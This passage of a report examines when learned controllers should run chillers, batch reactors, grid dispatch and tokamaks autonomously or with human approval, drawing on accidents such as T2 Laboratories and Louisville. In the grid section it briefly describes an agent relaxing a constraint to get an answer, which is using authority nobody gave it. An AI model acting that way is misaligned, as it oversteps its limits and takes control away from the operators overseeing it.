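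Conditions would be harder in a data centre. Suppose a hall warms by 1 degree a minute after losing its cooling, and its equipment overheats after a rise of 8 degrees. The controller would complete one more cycle in that time, so the plant would need an automatic fallback that acts within a few minutes. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* points out that spare chillers offer limited protection if the fault is in controls they share. One remedy is to leave the spare chiller under the old rules, so that the learned controller cannot operate it.

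Measuring the benefit is easier where engineers can control the demand. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), researchers compared a learned controller with the old rules on a real factory energy system while holding the heat demand and the power use of other processes fixed. Engineers can't fix the demand in an occupied office, so the comparison there needs the longer switchback.

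### A batch reactor that can run away

In the second invented case, a plant makes a chemical in batches. A learned controller would adjust heating and cooling to shorten each batch by half an hour. If the mixture gets too hot, a second reaction starts to produce heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. The model was trained on several hundred successful batches, and this did not happen in any of them.

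A long run of batches without an accident proves little about the risk of a rare one. In 2007, T2 Laboratories in Florida, in a process that did not involve a learned controller, was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive when operators reported a cooling problem. The reactor burst about ten minutes later and killed four people, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Finds T2 Laboratories Explosion Caused by Failure of Cooling System* (2009). By the rule of three, 174 batches without an explosion are compatible with an explosion rate as high as one in 58. The dangerous reaction began slightly above the normal production temperature, so a model trained only on normal batches would have had no data on it.

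The second accident killed two people at a caramel-colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2024. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) gives the timeline. At 2:39 p.m., a vent valve closed without a command. A minute later, the conventional controller sent a command to open it, but it stayed shut, and the plant had no data on the valve's position. A learned controller that recorded only commands would have treated the valve as open.

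Operators watched the pressure and temperature rise but didn't know why. A technician tried to open the valve with a wrench at 2:53. The emergency relief system opened at 2:54, and the reactor ruptured at 2:57. The plant's procedures required evacuation once the reactor exceeded its safe limits, but no alarm signaled that it had, and poorly trained staff stayed to find the fault.

The timeline shows why the definition of process safety time matters. Under EEMUA's definition, the time starts when the valve failed, so the staff had 18 minutes. Dearden counts from when the protective function trips. A function that tripped when the relief system opened would have had three minutes, or 90 seconds under the rule of thumb. It could have done little by then, because the cooling water was already on and couldn't stop the reaction.

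An envelope based on normal operation wouldn't have helped either. In later laboratory tests, the main heat-producing reaction started at 243°F, below the reactor's usual target of 300°F. The factory had made the same product in that reactor at least four times in the previous month without trouble, because the open vent kept the pressure down.

**The controller should not act on its own to heat, cool, feed or vent while a runaway is possible.** It fails the criterion that errors be contained, and neither good average performance nor an operator's approval can make up for that. Between batches, it can suggest a new recipe for chemists to test in a laboratory before anyone uses it. It could also control steps that can't start the reaction, such as washing the empty vessel.

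This conclusion could change if the plant had other ways to contain the worst case. Engineers would have to measure the runaway reaction, size the relief system for it and install a shutdown that acts while cooling can still stop the reaction. In Louisville, the existing relief system would have needed to be four times larger. These measures are necessary whether a person or the controller runs the reactor, and for a plant that lacks them, putting them in place is more urgent than shortening its batches.

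### Grid dispatch every fifteen minutes

In the third case, a learned controller proposes how much power each generator in a region should produce over the next 15 minutes. Zhang and colleagues assign this decision to approval by checkpoints. It requires information from many sources, operators can partly correct an error in the next cycle, and people have minutes to react. Dispatchers couldn't keep up if they had to review every result.

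A rough calculation supports this. An eight-hour shift contains 32 cycles. A dispatcher who spent three minutes on each plan would need 96 minutes, but nobody can properly check hundreds of generator outputs in three minutes. If only a quarter of the plans went to the dispatcher, checking those eight for ten minutes each would take 80 minutes.

The controller should make small adjustments on its own, and a dispatcher should approve everything else. That includes any plan that switches a line, uses reserves or moves a generator outside its authorised range, and any action proposed when no plan satisfies every constraint. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that relaxes a constraint to get an answer is using authority nobody gave it. A controller with a fixed set of actions can't relax a constraint by itself, but the program around it might.

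Every plan should also pass a simulation before it takes effect. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) tested a controller on 764 scenarios in a simulated grid with 62 generators. An optimisation program running alone completed only 70 scenarios, mostly because it called for changes the generators couldn't make. Inside a larger controller that simulated its proposals before using them, the same program halved the number of failures of this kind, from 14 to 7.

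Human approval is too slow to stop a fast collapse. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after rising voltage and a chain of generator disconnections, according to the European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026). The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, a tenth of one dispatch cycle, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Dispatchers can protect the grid from such events only beforehand, by approving plans that leave enough margin. Once a collapse begins, automatic protection has to respond.

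ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* identifies that day's blackout as the first in continental Europe to involve a cascade with rising voltages, so no controller there could have encountered one in earlier operation. Many dispatch calculations also use a simplified grid model that leaves out voltage, so a plan could pass the simulation and still contribute to the same kind of failure.

### Processes too fast for approval

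Some processes change too fast for a person to intervene. In a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, the plasma can drift up or down within milliseconds. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) tested a learned controller on simulations of four past experiments. The controller returned the plasma to its target in 10 to 19 milliseconds in all four, and later took over vertical control on the real machine.

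*Builder, Defender, Breaker* holds that when a decision leaves too little time for review, the choice is between autonomous operation and no automation. Plants usually have a third option, a conventional automatic controller with a long record. A person can't approve either controller's actions in time, so human approval isn't a reason to prefer one over the other. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) accept full automation where people are physically too slow, provided the system's design and safeguards ensure safety.

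The proven controller should stay in charge unless the learned one beats it on the same tests by a margin that matters. Average results aren't enough to decide this, because performance can vary widely between cases. In the tokamak simulations, the plasma overshot its target by 6 millimetres in one case and 37 in another, although the controller recovered both times. If the learned controller is put in charge, the proven one should run beside it, ready to take over within milliseconds.

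Controllers are easier to compare on a tokamak than on a chiller plant because a tokamak runs in short, separate experiments. Engineers can choose the controller for each experiment at random and get many independent comparisons. People can also examine the results and change the limits between experiments.

Replacing a conventional controller that already works well may bring no worthwhile gain. ENEOS Materials deliberately left such controllers in place when it chose the Yokkaichi column.

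### When advice never produces the evidence

Running a learned controller in advisory mode may never produce the evidence that some engineers would require before letting any such controller act on its own. Operators tend to accept suggestions that resemble what they would have done anyway, so the log gains few examples of the actions that could make the controller better than the operators. After five years, the plant could have half a million recommendations on record and still lack the data to show what happens at 48°F.

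Limited randomised trials can resolve this deadlock at a limited cost. Suppose engineers are confident that a higher setpoint would waste at most 10 kW. Using it on 45 randomly chosen days would waste no more than 10,800 kWh, which costs €1,620 at the earlier price. If the setpoint saves 10 kW, using it all year would save the plant about €13,000. Operators can still veto individual days before the coin toss that decides which setpoint to use.

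This reply works for the chillers and for small dispatch adjustments. It fails for the reactor, because engineers can't randomise actions that might push it towards a runaway reaction. The reactor's controller may have to remain advisory permanently, and the plant should compare the value of the controller's advice with that of any other advice.

### What it costs to keep a person

Human operators also make mistakes, so keeping one in the loop can reduce safety as well as savings. In November 2025, staff at a data centre near Chicago failed to follow the procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system became overloaded, and markets run by CME Group stopped for more than ten hours (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). Nobody has shown that a learned controller would have prevented this.

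Requiring the operator's approval reduces safety when harm develops faster than the operator can answer, or when so many requests arrive that the operator stops reading them. It reduces savings without improving safety when, as with the chillers, the controller chooses better than the operator and the envelope already prevents serious harm.

Involving a person is worthwhile when a decision is infrequent and consequential, leaves time for thought and depends on something the sensors don't measure. Relaxing a grid constraint is one example. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend mandatory approval for restoring service after a failure. They also allow one system to use several forms of oversight at once, so a plant can oversee different equipment in different ways.

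### Quiet periods, artificial faults and simulation

A controller that gains autonomy in stages can advance through luck. Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania told the Finnish trade magazine ETN that AI in industrial networks should start with narrow tasks and gain freedom as things work. He also said it should present a plan for undoing each change before making it. But things may work only because nothing difficult has happened yet, so a controller introduced in a mild year would advance faster than an identical one introduced in a hot year.

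Engineers can create some difficult conditions deliberately. On a mild day, with the fallback ready, they can add 2°F to one sensor's reading before it reaches the controller, freeze another reading for ten minutes, or cut the connection to the cloud. Operators still have the true readings, and the engineers time how long the plant takes to respond. Engineers have to simulate conditions that are too dangerous or rare to create, such as a heatwave with a broken chiller.

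*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) turns simulated stress tests into a formal decision to deploy a controller, reject it, or abstain and use a conventional one. Before testing, engineers specify a mix of conditions and the highest failure rate they will accept. The experiments used 70% normal operation and 30% stress, such as sensor noise, delay and drift, and allowed failure in at most 5% of scenarios. The program then concentrates its simulations on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, and compares its risk estimates with results from other controllers.

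In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the controllers that this method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method reached a definite decision for 88.6% of controllers.

The formal guarantee is weaker than those figures suggest. Under it, a controller drawn from the same population has at most a 10% chance of being both approved and unsafe. If the method approved half of the controllers, up to a fifth of the approved ones could be unsafe. The guarantee assumes that the plant's controller resembles the 500 used for calibration, and it covers only the chosen mixture of conditions. A controller can also count as safe while failing in 5% of scenarios, which would be far too often if a failure meant an explosion.

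Artificial faults have the same limitation, because engineers can inject only the faults they think of. The managers in Louisville didn't know that their sugar could decompose so violently, so they would have left that reaction out of any simulator. Fault tests can justify a wider envelope against known problems, but they don't replace relief valves and interlocks sized for the worst physical case. Engineers can leave the proven controller in charge under conditions they can't create or credibly simulate, until the learned controller has run under those conditions in shadow mode.
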